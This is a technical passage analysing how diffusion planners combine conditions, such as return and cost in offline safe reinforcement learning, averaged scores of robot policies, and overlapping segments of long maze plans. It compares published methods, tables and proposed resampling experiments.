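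Selection avoids the errors of adding scores at intermediate noise, but it can only pick from the planner's proposals. If two conditions rarely occur together in them, most of the batch is useless. For combined obstacles, Ioannidis and colleagues provide a video but no success rate. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) likewise shows collision guidance working with comfort or drivable-area guidance in selected traffic scenes. These scenes show that the combination is possible, but not how reliable it is.

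### Is a feasible combination enough?

Ajay and colleagues claim that conditions need not be strictly independent if they are feasible. If they are right, users could ignore correlations in the training data and check only whether a request is possible. Ajay and colleagues report incoherent behaviour for infeasible requests and illustrate it with videos.

In the gait experiment by Ajay and colleagues, what their claim predicts depends on what it means to "satisfy" a label. If "bound" means bounding throughout, as it did in every demonstration, no trajectory can satisfy both labels and the claim predicts incoherent behavior, yet they present the result as a success. If "bound" means bounding for part of the run, a trajectory can satisfy both labels, but the model never learned the label in that sense. The claim is hard to refute if either meaning can be chosen after seeing the result.

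The navigation results count against the claim. In the scenes for "avoid a region, walk through a region and yield", two methods that do not add scores succeeded in 20% and 10% of runs, so the request was feasible in some of those scenes, but adding scores failed in all of them. The scenes clearly affected the results, because a request for the same three specifications plus a second region to avoid succeeded 46% of the time in its own scenes, and an extra condition cannot make a given scene easier.

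Physical feasibility is also too weak a requirement, because the composed density gives zero probability to behaviour that never appears in the recordings. It is better to require that some trajectories are reasonably probable under each condition separately, as in the ring between the circles. Even this does not guarantee success. In the earlier example with 100 trajectories, fast and safe runs made up only 28% of the composed distribution.

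A direct test of the claim would vary how often two conditions occur together and keep everything else the same. None of the Decision Diffuser experiments did this. Each used one dataset per task, and Ajay and colleagues did not report how correlated the conditions were in it. Before fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues' planner met five of its specifications between 27 and 48% of the time and avoided a specified region 100% of the time. They did not report how often it met two specifications at once, so readers cannot calculate the correlation.

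A targeted search found no planner study that varies the correlation in the training data, as the coloured-digit experiments did for images. The closest result was *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025), which tests a planner on combinations of state elements that are missing from the training data. However, correlation can also cause problems when every combination is present.

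A researcher could run the missing experiment on the navigation task, because its training trajectories come from a simulator and short programs can label each one for all six specifications. The researcher could draw several training sets in which "pass on the left" and "walk through the region" occur together at different rates, keep the same kinds of trajectory within each combination, and test every planner on the same scenes.

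## Offline datasets in which reward and cost are correlated

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a robot's controller on a fixed set of recorded runs, with no further trials. Each time step in a run has a reward and a cost, and the cost is positive when the robot breaks a rule, for example by leaving a permitted area. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, and the total cost is the sum of the costs. The goal is to get the highest possible return while keeping the average total cost below a limit.

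In many of these datasets, the runs with the highest returns also have high costs. A planner conditioned on high return and low cost must go against this correlation, as the delivery robot had to.

### How researchers collect the data

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard collection, DSRL, in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has more than 75,000 runs from 38 tasks in three simulators, in which robots run, circle or reach goals among hazards, and cars drive through traffic. They collected the robot runs by training existing safe-learning algorithms under many cost limits, so the runs range from cautious to reckless. For the driving tasks, they varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver.

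They then merged the runs and applied a density filter, which deletes surplus runs wherever many have nearly the same return and cost. The proportions of runs with different returns and costs depend on this filter as well as on the robots. The paper gives scatter plots rather than a correlation coefficient, which would describe the filtered sample more than the task.

In the plots for most tasks, the highest recorded return rises with cost. The rules of the tasks explain much of this. In the "Run" tasks, a robot earns reward for speed but incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed threshold. In the "Circle" tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area.

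The trade-off between reward and cost is missing from many tasks with random layouts, such as those in which a robot must reach a goal among hazards. A lucky layout leaves a clear path, so some runs combine a high return with no cost. Liu and colleagues note that the trade-off reappears when they average each policy over many episodes. A planner starts from the state it observes, so lucky runs from other layouts may not help it. A plot of the whole dataset can therefore make a request look feasible when it is impossible from the current state.

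Imitation gives a rough measure of the trade-off. The benchmark scales returns so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest recorded for the task, and divides costs by the limit, so a cost above 1 is a violation. On the eight tasks from the BulletSafetyGym simulator, a policy that imitated all the runs averaged a return of 0.64 and a cost of 3.36, while one that imitated only the safe runs averaged 0.52 and 0.82. On the nine driving tasks, imitating only the safe runs lowered the return from 0.42 to 0.18 and the cost from 2.06 to 0.58.

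### Rare requests and requests beyond the frontier

A second paper from the same group, *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), describes the edge of a dataset with three functions. For a dataset $\mathcal T$ of runs $\tau$ with return $R(\tau)$ and cost $C(\tau)$, and a cost limit $\ell$, they are

$$\mathrm{PF}(\ell)=\max_{C(\tau)\le \ell}R(\tau),\qquad
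\mathrm{IPF}(\ell)=\max_{C(\tau)\ge \ell}R(\tau),\qquad
\mathrm{RF}(\ell)=\max_{C(\tau)=\ell}R(\tau).$$

The first is the best return within the limit, the second is the best return at or beyond it, and the third is the best return at exactly that cost. The difference $\varepsilon=\mathrm{PF}(\ell)-\mathrm{IPF}(\ell)$ shows whether staying within the limit means giving up return. If the best safe run has a return of 600 and the best unsafe run has 900, $\varepsilon$ is $-300$, and a planner that only maximises return will probably break the limit. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the run with the highest return in the dataset is also safe.

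The data contain no run that satisfies a request for a return above $\mathrm{RF}(\ell)$ at cost $\ell$. The frontier alone is not enough to tell whether such a run is impossible or was just never recorded. In a task that both rewards and penalises speed, the highest return and zero cost are incompatible by definition. In a driving task, however, a more skilful driver might have achieved both.

Requests below the frontier can still have very few examples. Suppose return and cost are jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.8, and a user wants a run in the top quarter for return and the lowest quarter for cost. In a dataset of 2,000 runs, about the average per task in DSRL, roughly three runs (0.16%) would qualify, compared with 125 (6.25%) if return and cost were independent. Each label is common on its own, so the scores for each may be accurate over most of the data but poor near those three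 runs.

Changing the sampling weights helps only when the dataset contains suitable runs. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the weight of runs whose cost exceeds a reference value and emphasises high-return runs whose cost is within or near it. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) tested a similar weighting, which worked on a dataset with full coverage but not on a "tempting" dataset, in which runs with high return and low cost are scarce. They concluded that the tempting dataset lacked the necessary data.

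### Adding guidance for return and cost

The first design applies the added-scores rule to a return label $y^r$ and a cost label $y^c$:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)+\omega\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y^r,k)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)\big]+\omega\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y^c,k)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)\big].$$

The formula assumes that return and cost are independent given the noisy trajectory. Each training run needs only one of the labels. When the requested return and cost conflict, the two terms oppose each other, and the formula does not prioritize safety. As in the earlier Gaussian example, guidance is also too weak when a request goes against the correlation.

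*CDCP* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this rule in a diffusion policy for nine driving tasks. One network generates 32 actions at a time from recent observations, a description of the task, and labels for the reward and cost of the rest of the run. The derivation assumes that the two labels are independent given the noisy actions, which is doubtful here even if the actions have no noise. The surrounding traffic affects both labels, but the actions do not record it. Both labels also depend on events long after the 32 actions. For example, a run that ends early has less time to accumulate either reward or cost.

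The derivation also introduces the weight $\omega$ by treating both density ratios as equal to one, so that raising them to a power changes nothing. But if they were, the labels would give no guidance. The weight is better understood as the usual heuristic for strengthening a condition.

The training procedure creates another problem. As the paper describes it, training gives the network either both labels or neither, but the sampler uses predictions conditioned on one label at a time. The network would have to extrapolate to these single-label inputs.

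To handle the conflict between reward and cost, Guan and colleagues multiply the requested return by a factor below one, because a run within the cost limit cannot earn the task's maximum. They also update the cost label as the car uses up its budget. The table compares CDCP with CMTDiff, an existing diffusion model to which they added classifier-free guidance for cost. Returns and costs are in the simulator's own units, averaged over the nine tasks.

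| Cost limit | CDCP return | CDCP cost | CMTDiff return | CMTDiff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 285.8 | 29.3 | 278.4 | 33.9 |
| 25 | 270.5 | 23.1 | 246.6 | 30.3 |
| 20 | 254.1 | 19.9 | 223.2 | 26.4 |
| 0 | 163.8 | 1.3 | 168.9 | 13.4 |

CDCP's cost follows the limit closely without retraining, although it does not quite reach zero. Lowering the limit from 30 to 20 reduces the return by 11%, and lowering it to 0 reduces the return by 43%. A version of Decision Diffuser adapted to these tasks also stayed within the limit of 25, with a cost of 21.5, but its return was only 63.5. The results may be somewhat optimistic because they come from the best saved model of each of three training runs, tested on ten episodes.

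Added scores can therefore control cost on average in this benchmark, despite the doubtful assumption. But CDCP also differs from CMTDiff in how it represents tasks and balances their training losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the guidance rule. When Guan and colleagues removed the cost condition, the return rose and the cost went far over the limit. They did not vary $\omega$ or give the network both labels at once during sampling. Testing the joint input would need only a small change to the sampler, and the network is already trained on it.

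### Joint conditioning on return and cost

The second design gives the network both labels together:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)+\omega\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y^r,y^c,k)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)\big].$$

A jointly conditioned model makes no independence assumption, because the joint score already contains the interaction term. Training it requires both labels for every run, which is difficult when different people label different demonstrations. These datasets meet that requirement because their logs contain reward and cost at every step, so the main practical reason for adding scores, a lack of jointly labelled data, does not apply.

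Yao and colleagues use joint conditioning to create training data instead of plans. Their diffusion model generates short sequences of states from a recorded starting state, given a target cost and return. An inverse dynamics model infers the actions, and two more networks estimate the reward and cost of each step. A conventional offline algorithm, BCQ-Lag, then learns a policy from the generated data.

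They tested this on six tasks with tempting datasets. BCQ-Lag trained on the original data broke the limit on all six, with an average cost of 3.2 times the limit and a return of 0.78. When trained on the generated data, it stayed within the limit on all six, with an average cost of 0.53 and a return of 0.55. When a conditional variational autoencoder generated the data instead, the policy was safe on only one task, and the data hardly changed with the requested return and cost. The diffusion model's data changed with both, so the conditioning probably explains much of the improvement. They did not test a version with added scores.

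Joint conditioning does not set which target takes priority when the two conflict. If no recorded run has the requested pair, the network must extrapolate, and it may fall short of the target return or exceed the safety limit. For example, Liu and colleagues tested the Constrained Decision Transformer, which is not a diffusion model but is also conditioned on a target return and a target cost, from which it predicts actions in sequence. When they held the target cost fixed and raised the target return, the actual return levelled off, while the actual cost kept rising and eventually passed the limit.

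That happened in a version without the paper's relabelling step, which teaches the network to put the limit first:

1. Choose a cost $\ell$ at random, and a return above the best recorded at that cost.
2. Find the recorded run with the highest return among those with a cost of at most $\ell$.
3. Add a copy of that run to the training data, with the impossible request as its label.

Across five tasks, relabelling lowered the average cost from 1.54 to 0.72 times the limit. It brought the cost from above the limit to below it on every task. The return, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell only from 85.0 to 83.0. The procedure doesn't require a transformer, so a jointly conditioned diffusion planner could use it too.

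### A cost condition with a reward gradient

A third design conditions the model on cost and steers it towards reward with a separate network. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call their version Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD). Its target is

$$p^\star(x_0\mid \ell)\propto q(x_0)\,\mathbb 1[C(x_0)\le \ell]\,e^{\lambda R(x_0)} .$$

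The limit $\ell$ excludes unsafe trajectories, and the exponential favours high returns among those that remain. The sampler approximates this target with the score

$$(1+w)\,s_\theta(x_k,\ell)-w\,s_\theta(x_k,\varnothing)+\lambda\nabla_{x_k}R_\phi(x_k),$$

where $s_\theta$ is the learned score and $R_\phi$ is a network that predicts return from a noisy trajectory. The first two terms are classifier-free guidance for the cost limit, and the last is the gradient guidance that Diffuser used. The cost and return labels could in principle come from different runs.

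The target gives safety absolute priority, but the sampler adds separate terms for return and cost. This sum is exact only if the preference for return is independent of the cost limit given the noisy trajectory. The predictor $R_\phi$ averages over all the clean trajectories that could have produced $x_k$, including those that break the limit. The correct return term would average $e^{\lambda R}$ over only the safe trajectories, then take the gradient of the logarithm.

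Suppose the two features in the Gaussian example are return and cost, with correlation 0.8, and the cost is fixed at a requested value rather than capped. The correct gradient then has no component along the cost, but the predictor's gradient raises the cost by 0.17 units for each unit it raises the return at noise variance 0.1, by 0.59 at variance 1 and by 0.77 at variance 10.

Chen and colleagues call this effect reward-induced cost drift. They attribute it to trajectories where the gradients of return and cost point in similar directions, so a change that raises one also raises the other. In the Gaussian example, return and cost are separate features, and their gradients are perpendicular on clean trajectories. The drift in that example therefore comes entirely from the correlation and the noise. Both mechanisms could operate in a real dataset.

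Their remedy changes the predictor's training target to

$$\hat R(x_0)=R(x_0)+r_{\mathrm{us}}\,h_f(x_0),\qquad r_{\mathrm{us}}<0,$$

where $h_f$ is 1 if the trajectory incurs any cost in its first $f$ steps and 0 otherwise. The planner executes those steps before it replans, so it cannot undo their cost. The penalty is large enough to rank every trajectory with an early cost below every trajectory without one:

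$$r_{\mathrm{us}}<\frac{(r_{\min}-r_{\max})(1-\gamma^L)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards per step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L$ is the length of the plan. The penalty ignores the limit, so an early cost that a generous budget would allow receives the same treatment as one that a strict budget forbids.

Chen and colleagues prove that relabelling gives a lower cost than ordinary reward guidance if early cost and total cost tend to increase together along the sampling path and the errors of a first-order approximation are small. The result compares two samplers and does not guarantee that either stays within the limit. Relabelling also omits the interaction term, although it makes the predictor less likely to point towards costly trajectories. Training the return predictor on safe runs, with the limit as an extra input, would follow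 the chain rule more closely, as double guidance does.

SDGD was tested on all 38 DSRL tasks with a cost limit of 10, which is stricter than most of the benchmark's limits.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDGD | 36 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| FISOR, another diffusion method | 27 | 0.35 | 1.90 |
| CAPS, which switches between policies | 21 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
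| Constrained Decision Transformer | 16 | 0.41 | 2.61 |
| TREBI, a diffusion planner with classifier guidance | 15 | 0.28 | 1.94 |

SDGD also had the highest return among the safe methods on 21 tasks. A single trained model adapted to safety budgets of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks, and to a budget that changed from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode. These tests vary the safety budget but do not vary the requested return independently of it.

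### Changing the weights and swapping the roles

The most useful ablation on combining conditions varies both the cost weight $w$ and the reward weight $\lambda$ on the driving tasks. Each cell gives the return, then the cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Reward weight $\lambda$ | $w=1$ | $w=2$ | $w=4$ | $w=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39, 0.14 | 0.40, 0.13 | 0.41, 0.11 | 0.41, 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.42, 0.36 | 0.43, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.16 |
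| 0.04 | 0.49, 0.78 | 0.44, 0.59 | 0.42, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.18 |
| 0.08 | 0.51, 1.84 | 0.46, 0.87 | 0.45, 0.52 | 0.31, 0.21 |

Only one of the 16 settings exceeds the cost limit. With the lowest cost weight, stronger reward guidance raises the return but also rapidly raises the cost, so the limit in the target distribution is not a hard limit in practice. With the highest cost weight, increasing $\lambda$ from 0.02 to 0.08 lowers the return from 0.43 to 0.31 and slightly raises the cost. A trade-off between reward and safety cannot explain this result, because both get worse. Two strong terms may push plans into regions where there is little data and the networks are unreliable, but the table is not enough to confirm this.

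Chen and colleagues also swapped the roles, using classifier-free guidance for return and a classifier's gradient for cost. The swapped version exceeded the cost limit on all the tasks they tried. On a simulated hopping robot, its cost was 1.92, compared with 0.34 for SDGD, and its return was 0.18, compared with 0.63. Both versions add two terms, so the way each term is estimated evidently matters. A separate test supports this explanation. On several tasks, the costs that classifiers predicted had a low and unstable correlation with the true costs. Poor cost estimates could therefore cause violations even if return and cost were independent.

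The relabelling ablation bears more directly on correlation. Without relabelling, stronger reward guidance raised the return but broke the cost limit. With relabelling, the planner stayed within the limit, and penalising costs over more of the early steps made it more cautious. Correlation between return and cost would produce these results, but the penalty also changes the planner's objective, and penalising early costs should make the planner safer whatever the correlation in the data. The ablations do not include a jointly conditioned version of the same network.

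### What benchmark averages can identify

A benchmark average above the cost limit means there was a violation, but many episodes can exceed the limit even when the average is below it. For example, if 15 of 20 episodes have no cost and the other five have a cost of 36 each, the average is 9. This counts as safe under a limit of 10, although a quarter of the episodes had more than three times the allowed cost. The usual definition of the problem permits this because it constrains only the expected cost, but someone who runs the robot may care about each episode.

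Small differences in cost also deserve caution. When Yao and colleagues increased the number of denoising steps from 10 to 20 to 40, the cost went from 0.72 to 0.45 to 0.99 on one task and from 0.16 to 0.79 to 0.00 on another, while the returns hardly changed. The costs show no consistent trend, so a difference of half the limit between two methods could be chance when each has only three training runs.

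Results for the same method can differ between papers. In its original paper, the Constrained Decision Transformer stayed within a cost limit of 10 on all five tasks. When Chen and colleagues evaluated it with the same limit, it exceeded the limit on three tasks with the same names, with costs of 1.44 to 1.60 times the limit. The original study used its own recordings and filtered them differently, so the shape of the dataset may explain part of the difference.

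Comparing methods on the same task can sometimes rule out a cause of failure. SDGD exceeded the cost limit on two tasks, one with a circling drone (cost 4.56) and one with a simple circling robot (cost 2.74). On each task, at least two other methods stayed within the limit and earned higher returns, so the requests were feasible and the data contained enough information for some methods to meet them. SDGD's failures could still come from dependence, errors in the learned scores or trouble executing the plans.

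Published ablations that change the data usually change several things at once. A filter in DSRL makes a dataset tempting by discarding the top half of the returns among runs in the lower half of the cost range. This strengthens the correlation, but it also removes examples needed for safe, high-return plans. Liu and colleagues instead deleted runs with high return and excessive cost. Ordinary algorithms that ignored cost then became much safer, but they also had fewer unsafe runs to imitate.

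### A resampling test

An experiment could separate these causes by drawing three training sets from one dataset. The DSRL task in which a four-legged robot runs between two boundaries would be suitable. It has 1,816 runs of at most 200 steps, so a plan could cover a whole run and determine its return and cost. A researcher would split the runs into four groups, by high or low return and high or low cost, and draw the training sets from these groups if the rarest one is large enough.

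| Training set | High return, low cost | High return, high cost | Low return, low cost | Low return, high cost | Correlation of high return with high cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Large, correlated | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Large, balanced | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 |

The correlated set should contain every run in the small set plus 800 more, so both have the same 50 examples of the requested combination. If adding scores worked less well on the correlated set, a shortage of those examples could not fully explain the difference. The two balanced sets have the same correlation but different numbers of examples, so comparing them would show the effect of having fewer examples.

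Every sampler should use the same network. The researcher would train it on each run with both labels, only the return label, only the cost label, or neither, which avoids the gap in CDCP's procedure. The researcher could then compare joint conditioning, added scores, and added scores with a Markov chain Monte Carlo correction at each noise level. All three samplers would start from the same states and be conditioned on high return and low cost.

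If joint conditioning worked equally well on the small balanced set and the correlated set, but added scores did worse on the correlated set, the drop would come from either the combination rule or the separate scores it uses. An accurate correction would show which, because it fixes only the rule's error. If all three samplers did better on the large balanced set than on the small one, the likely problem would be too little data. In the coloured-digit experiments, joint conditioning stayed nearly perfect under uneven coverage while added scores lost accuracy, but nobody has shown that planners behave the same way.

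SDGD could run on the same three datasets in two versions, one with its usual return predictor and one whose predictor also receives the cost limit. Both should use the original returns, without the penalty for early costs. If dependence causes the cost drift, the drift should grow with the correlation in the first version and stay small in the second.

Each plan needs two scores, one from applying the task's reward and cost rules to the planned states and actions, and one from executing the plan in the simulator. If a plan meets the cost limit on the first score but exceeds it on the second, better guidance may not fix the problem. The first tests should execute whole plans without replanning, since replanning could hide an error or repeat it. Requests for combinations of reward and cost beyond the recorded frontier should be tested separately, because a failure there may only mean that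 no such run exists.

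## Robot policies and plan segments combined by their scores

A sampler can also combine scores from whole policies that perform the same task, or from short segments that must join into one long plan. Either way, it combines the scores at every noise level, as the added-scores rule does, but the policies or segments are not separate requests.

### Averaging the scores of two policies

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, combine trained robot policies without further training. One policy might see camera images and the other a point cloud, a set of points in space measured by a depth camera. At each denoising step, both networks evaluate the same noisy action sequence, and the sampler uses a weighted average of their scores:

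$$\hat s = w\,s_1+(1-w)\,s_2,\qquad 0\le w\le 1 .$$

Cao and colleagues choose $w$ by running the robot with each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one with the highest success rate.

If the two policies share an unconditional score $s_\varnothing$, the average equals

$$s_\varnothing+w\,(s_1-s_\varnothing)+(1-w)(s_2-s_\varnothing),$$

which is the added-scores rule with guidance weights that sum to one. The unconditional score cancels, so nobody has to train a model for it. The ordinary rule gives each condition a weight of one, so for two conditions the weights sum to two.

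Whether it is better to average two policies' scores or add their guidance depends on how much the policies' inputs overlap. If both policies have learned the same distribution, averaging returns that distribution, while adding their guidance counts the same evidence twice. If the conditions are independent given the noisy trajectory, as the added-scores rule assumes, an equal average applies each condition at only half strength. Averaging the scores corresponds to combining the densities as $p_1^{\,w}\,p_2^{\,1-w}$, with the same fractional powers that Hinton needed for experts trained separately.

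Cao and colleagues argue that averaging two policies' scores prevents extreme behaviour because the combined score stays between the two. But the average can be worse than either policy's choice, because the average of two routes around an obstacle may run straight into it.

### What the theory guarantees

The theory treats the policies as two imperfect estimates of one true score. Each estimate equals the true score plus a fixed bias and a random error. The mean squared error of the average is then a quadratic function of $w$, so some weight does at least as well as the better policy. If there is no bias and the random errors have variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ and covariance $c$, the best weight on the first policy is

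$$w^\star=\frac{v_2-c}{v_1+v_2-2c},$$

provided that this lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the first policy has an error variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the first policy is 0.8, and the mixture's squared error is 0.80. With a correlation of 0.25, the lowest squared error is 0.94. At a correlation of 0.5, the best mixture gives the second policy no weight, and at higher correlations every mixture is worse than the first policy alone.

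Policies trained on the same demonstrations are likely to make correlated errors. If no demonstration shows how to recover from a slipping grip, two policies trained on them must both extrapolate and may make the same mistake. Their agreement is then weak evidence that the action is right. Averaging the scores of two equally accurate policies with equal weights halves the squared error if their errors are independent, but lowers it by only 10% if the correlation is 0.8. Different sensors or network designs may reduce the correlation, and Cao and colleagues suggest that this is why some pairs of policies gain more from being combined. They measured success rates, but not the correlation between score errors.

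A second theorem bounds the distance between the generated action sequence and the ideal one by the accumulated score error. Reducing the score error lowers this bound but does not necessarily raise the success rate. The best weight can differ between noise levels and actions, but the method uses one weight throughout.

### Success rates alone and combined

The table shows results for an image policy and a point-cloud policy on six simulated two-armed tasks from the RoboTwin benchmark, with 100 trials per weight. The averages and the choice of columns are based on the full results that Cao and colleagues report for each weight.

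| Task | Image policy (%) | Point-cloud policy (%) | Equal weights (%) | Best weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a mug | 10 | 21 | 17 | 23 |
| Open a laptop | 74 | 93 | 87 | 93 |
| Place a burger and fries | 49 | 72 | 65 | 78 |
| Put an object in a cabinet | 56 | 71 | 73 | 82 |
| Stack three bowls | 52 | 64 | 53 | 71 |
| Turn a switch | 38 | 71 | 56 | 71 |
| Average | 46.5 | 65.3 | 58.5 | 69.7 |

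Equal weights do worse on average than the point-cloud policy alone. On the switch task, every mixture did worse than that policy, and the 71% in the last column is the point-cloud policy's own result, with zero weight on the image policy. The best single weight for all six tasks, 0.1 on the image policy, gives an average of 67.8%, so about half of the reported gain depends on choosing a different weight for each task.

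Choosing the mixture with the best result also tends to overstate its success rate, because the best result is partly luck. At a true success rate of 70%, the standard error over 100 trials is 4.6 points. If nine mixtures were equally good, the highest measured rate would be about 7 points too high on average. New trials with the chosen weight would remove this bias. The bias cannot explain the largest gain, which was on a task of placing an empty cup. The policies alone succeeded in 42% and 62% of trials on that task, while five of the nine mixtures reached at least 84%.

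Some mixtures did worse than either policy alone. RDT, a large policy that also takes language instructions, stacked the bowls in 47% of trials, and the image policy did so in 52%. A mixture with a weight of 0.9 on RDT succeeded in 32%. On the cabinet task, the two policies succeeded in 32% and 56% of trials, and a mixture with a weight of 0.8 on RDT succeeded in 27%.

On four other simulated tasks, the best mixtures for five pairs of policies raised the average success rate by 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points over the stronger policy in the pair. The largest gain, from 78.8% to 86.4%, came from a pair in which each policy was better on some tasks. Using the better policy in that pair for each task would have given 84.1%.

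Cao and colleagues tried each of four tasks 20 times on a real robot at each mixing weight. The image policy succeeded in 31 of 80 trials, the point-cloud policy in 30, and the best mixture for each task in 43. Mixtures that used the same weight for all four tasks succeeded in 33 to 37. Mixing may therefore help a little on hardware, but these trials are too few to establish it.

A different operator, which Cao and colleagues call a logical AND, had much larger effects. It adjusts the weights at every denoising step so that the log-densities under both policies change at the same rate. On a task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, two policies that succeeded in 2% and 3% of trials reached 48% together, compared with 8% for the best fixed weight. Running each policy alone through a comparable sampler would show how much of this gain comes from combining them. On a task of pushing a T-shaped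 block, however, the operator lowered one policy's success rate from 40.0% to 36.3% or 37.4%, depending on which policy it was combined with.

### Joining overlapping segments

A planner trained on short trajectories may have to produce a much longer plan. In the mazes that Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, used for most of their tests, the training trajectories cover at most four blocks, but a test route can cover 30. Their planner, CompDiffuser, divides the route into overlapping segments $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K$ and models the whole plan as

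$$p(\tau\mid \text{start},\text{goal})\propto p(\tau_1\mid \text{start},\tau_2)\,p(\tau_K\mid\tau_{K-1},\text{goal})\prod_{k=2}^{K-1}p(\tau_k\mid\tau_{k-1},\tau_{k+1}).$$

One network supplies all these distributions:

1. The sampler draws separate Gaussian noise for every segment.
2. At each noise level, it denoises the segments in order. The network receives the noisy overlaps with the neighbouring segments, or the start or goal at the ends of the plan.
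3. At zero noise, the sampler blends the overlapping states into one path.

The model assumes that each segment is independent of the rest of the plan given its two neighbouring segments. This is reasonable for clean segments, because the neighbours fix where the segment must begin and end. But during sampling the network receives only noisy neighbours, which may leave the route uncertain, and segments farther away could help determine it. As with labels, independence given clean data does not imply independence given noisy data.

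The formula also does not factorise a joint distribution exactly. For two segments without a start or goal, it would give $p(\tau_1,\tau_2)^2/\big(p(\tau_1)\,p(\tau_2)\big)$, which counts the relation between them twice. CompDiffuser does not add these terms, because it uses each conditional distribution only to update its own segment.

Luo and colleagues compared CompDiffuser with Generative Skill Chaining, an older method that averages the two scores wherever segments overlap. Both methods used the same trained network. In the largest maze for a simulated point robot, without replanning, CompDiffuser succeeded in 51% of runs with seven segments and 50% with twelve. Averaging succeeded in 21% with seven segments, 2% with ten and none with twelve. With replanning, CompDiffuser succeeded in 68% of runs for the point robot and 65% for a four-legged one, compared with 29% and 20% for averaging.

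CompDiffuser's plans can still pass through walls. In one example, Luo and colleagues joined nine segments for the four-legged robot, using 29 numbers to describe each state. Several segments moved only two or three blocks, so the second had to cross a gap longer than any training trajectory covered, and it went through walls. Luo and colleagues attribute this to poor coordination between segments. Planning with 29 numbers per state also lowered the success rate in this maze to 28%, from 65% when the planner generated only horizontal positions. In another example, the plan was sound, but the inverse dynamics model failed to make a right turn and the robot got stuck.

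### Neighbouring segments that choose different routes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning*, give a more specific diagnosis, which they call a mode conflict. A mode is one of several separate groups of likely trajectories. Suppose a robot can take an upper or a lower corridor. If one segment enters the shared stretch through the upper corridor and the next leaves it through the lower one, each segment is a valid piece of some route, but the path that joins them crosses the wall.

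They trace the conflicts to the independent noise from which the segments start. Their remedy, MCDC, makes the starting noises correlated and leaves the network, the denoising steps and the blending unchanged. For segment $k$, the starting noise is

$$\epsilon_k=\sqrt{\rho_g}\,\epsilon_g+\sqrt{\frac{\rho_l}{d_k}}\sum_{e\ni k}\epsilon_e+\sqrt{1-\rho_g-\rho_l}\;\epsilon_{p,k}.$$

All segments share $\epsilon_g$, the two segments at each join $e$ share $\epsilon_e$, and each segment $k$ has its own $\epsilon_{p,k}$. The number of neighbours, $d_k$, is 1 at the ends of the plan and 2 elsewhere. The squared coefficients sum to one, so each segment still starts from the standard Gaussian noise that the network was trained on.

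In the maze tests, $\rho_g=0.15$ and $\rho_l=0.8$. Two neighbours in the middle of the plan then have a noise correlation of 0.55, and segments that are not neighbours have 0.15. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple model in which the sign of one number in the noise decides each segment's corridor. Neighbours with correlation $\chi$ agree with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\chi,$$

which is 50% for independent noise and 69% for a correlation of 0.55. Over the eight joins of a nine-segment plan, the expected number of conflicts falls from 4 to about 2.4. The model leaves out the information that neighbours exchange during denoising, so it does not predict how often real plans fail.

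This model also matches the overlap only loosely. The formula correlates states at the same position in consecutive segments, such as the tenth state of each. But the overlap is between the last 56 states of one 160-state segment and the first 56 of the next, and the formula gives these no shared noise. The benefit must therefore come from features that extend over a whole segment, such as its general position or direction. Sharing noise between the end of one segment and the beginning of the next would test the explanation more directly.

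Zhang and colleagues compared MCDC with CompDiffuser and with CDGS, which searches through many candidate segments during denoising. All three used the same trained network and could replan. The table gives success rates over five random seeds, with 100 runs per seed.

| Task | CompDiffuser (%) | CDGS (%) | MCDC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, giant maze | 68.0 | 71.6 | 77.6 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 83.6 | 85.2 | 96.0 |
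| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 65.2 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 73.8 | 65.0 | 79.8 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 42.0 | 38.2 | 54.6 |
| Four-legged robot moving a ball, open arena | 66.6 | 60.8 | 82.8 |

MCDC took about as long as CompDiffuser, 10 to 11 seconds per plan in the giant mazes, while CDGS took 58 to 74 seconds. Combining CDGS with correlated noise gave 83.4% for the point robot and 82.8% for the four-legged robot in the giant mazes, so the two partly complement each other. The humanoid results need some caution because Luo and colleagues reported 67% for CompDiffuser in the giant maze, well above both the 42.0% in this rerun and MCDC's 54.6%.

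Sharing noise only between neighbouring segments raised the success rate in the giant mazes to 73.2% for the point robot and 72.4% for the four-legged robot. Sharing noise only across all segments at once lowered it to 63.2% and 62.0%, below CompDiffuser. Coordinating segments where they join therefore matters more than giving the whole plan a common tendency.

### Bad segments and bad joins

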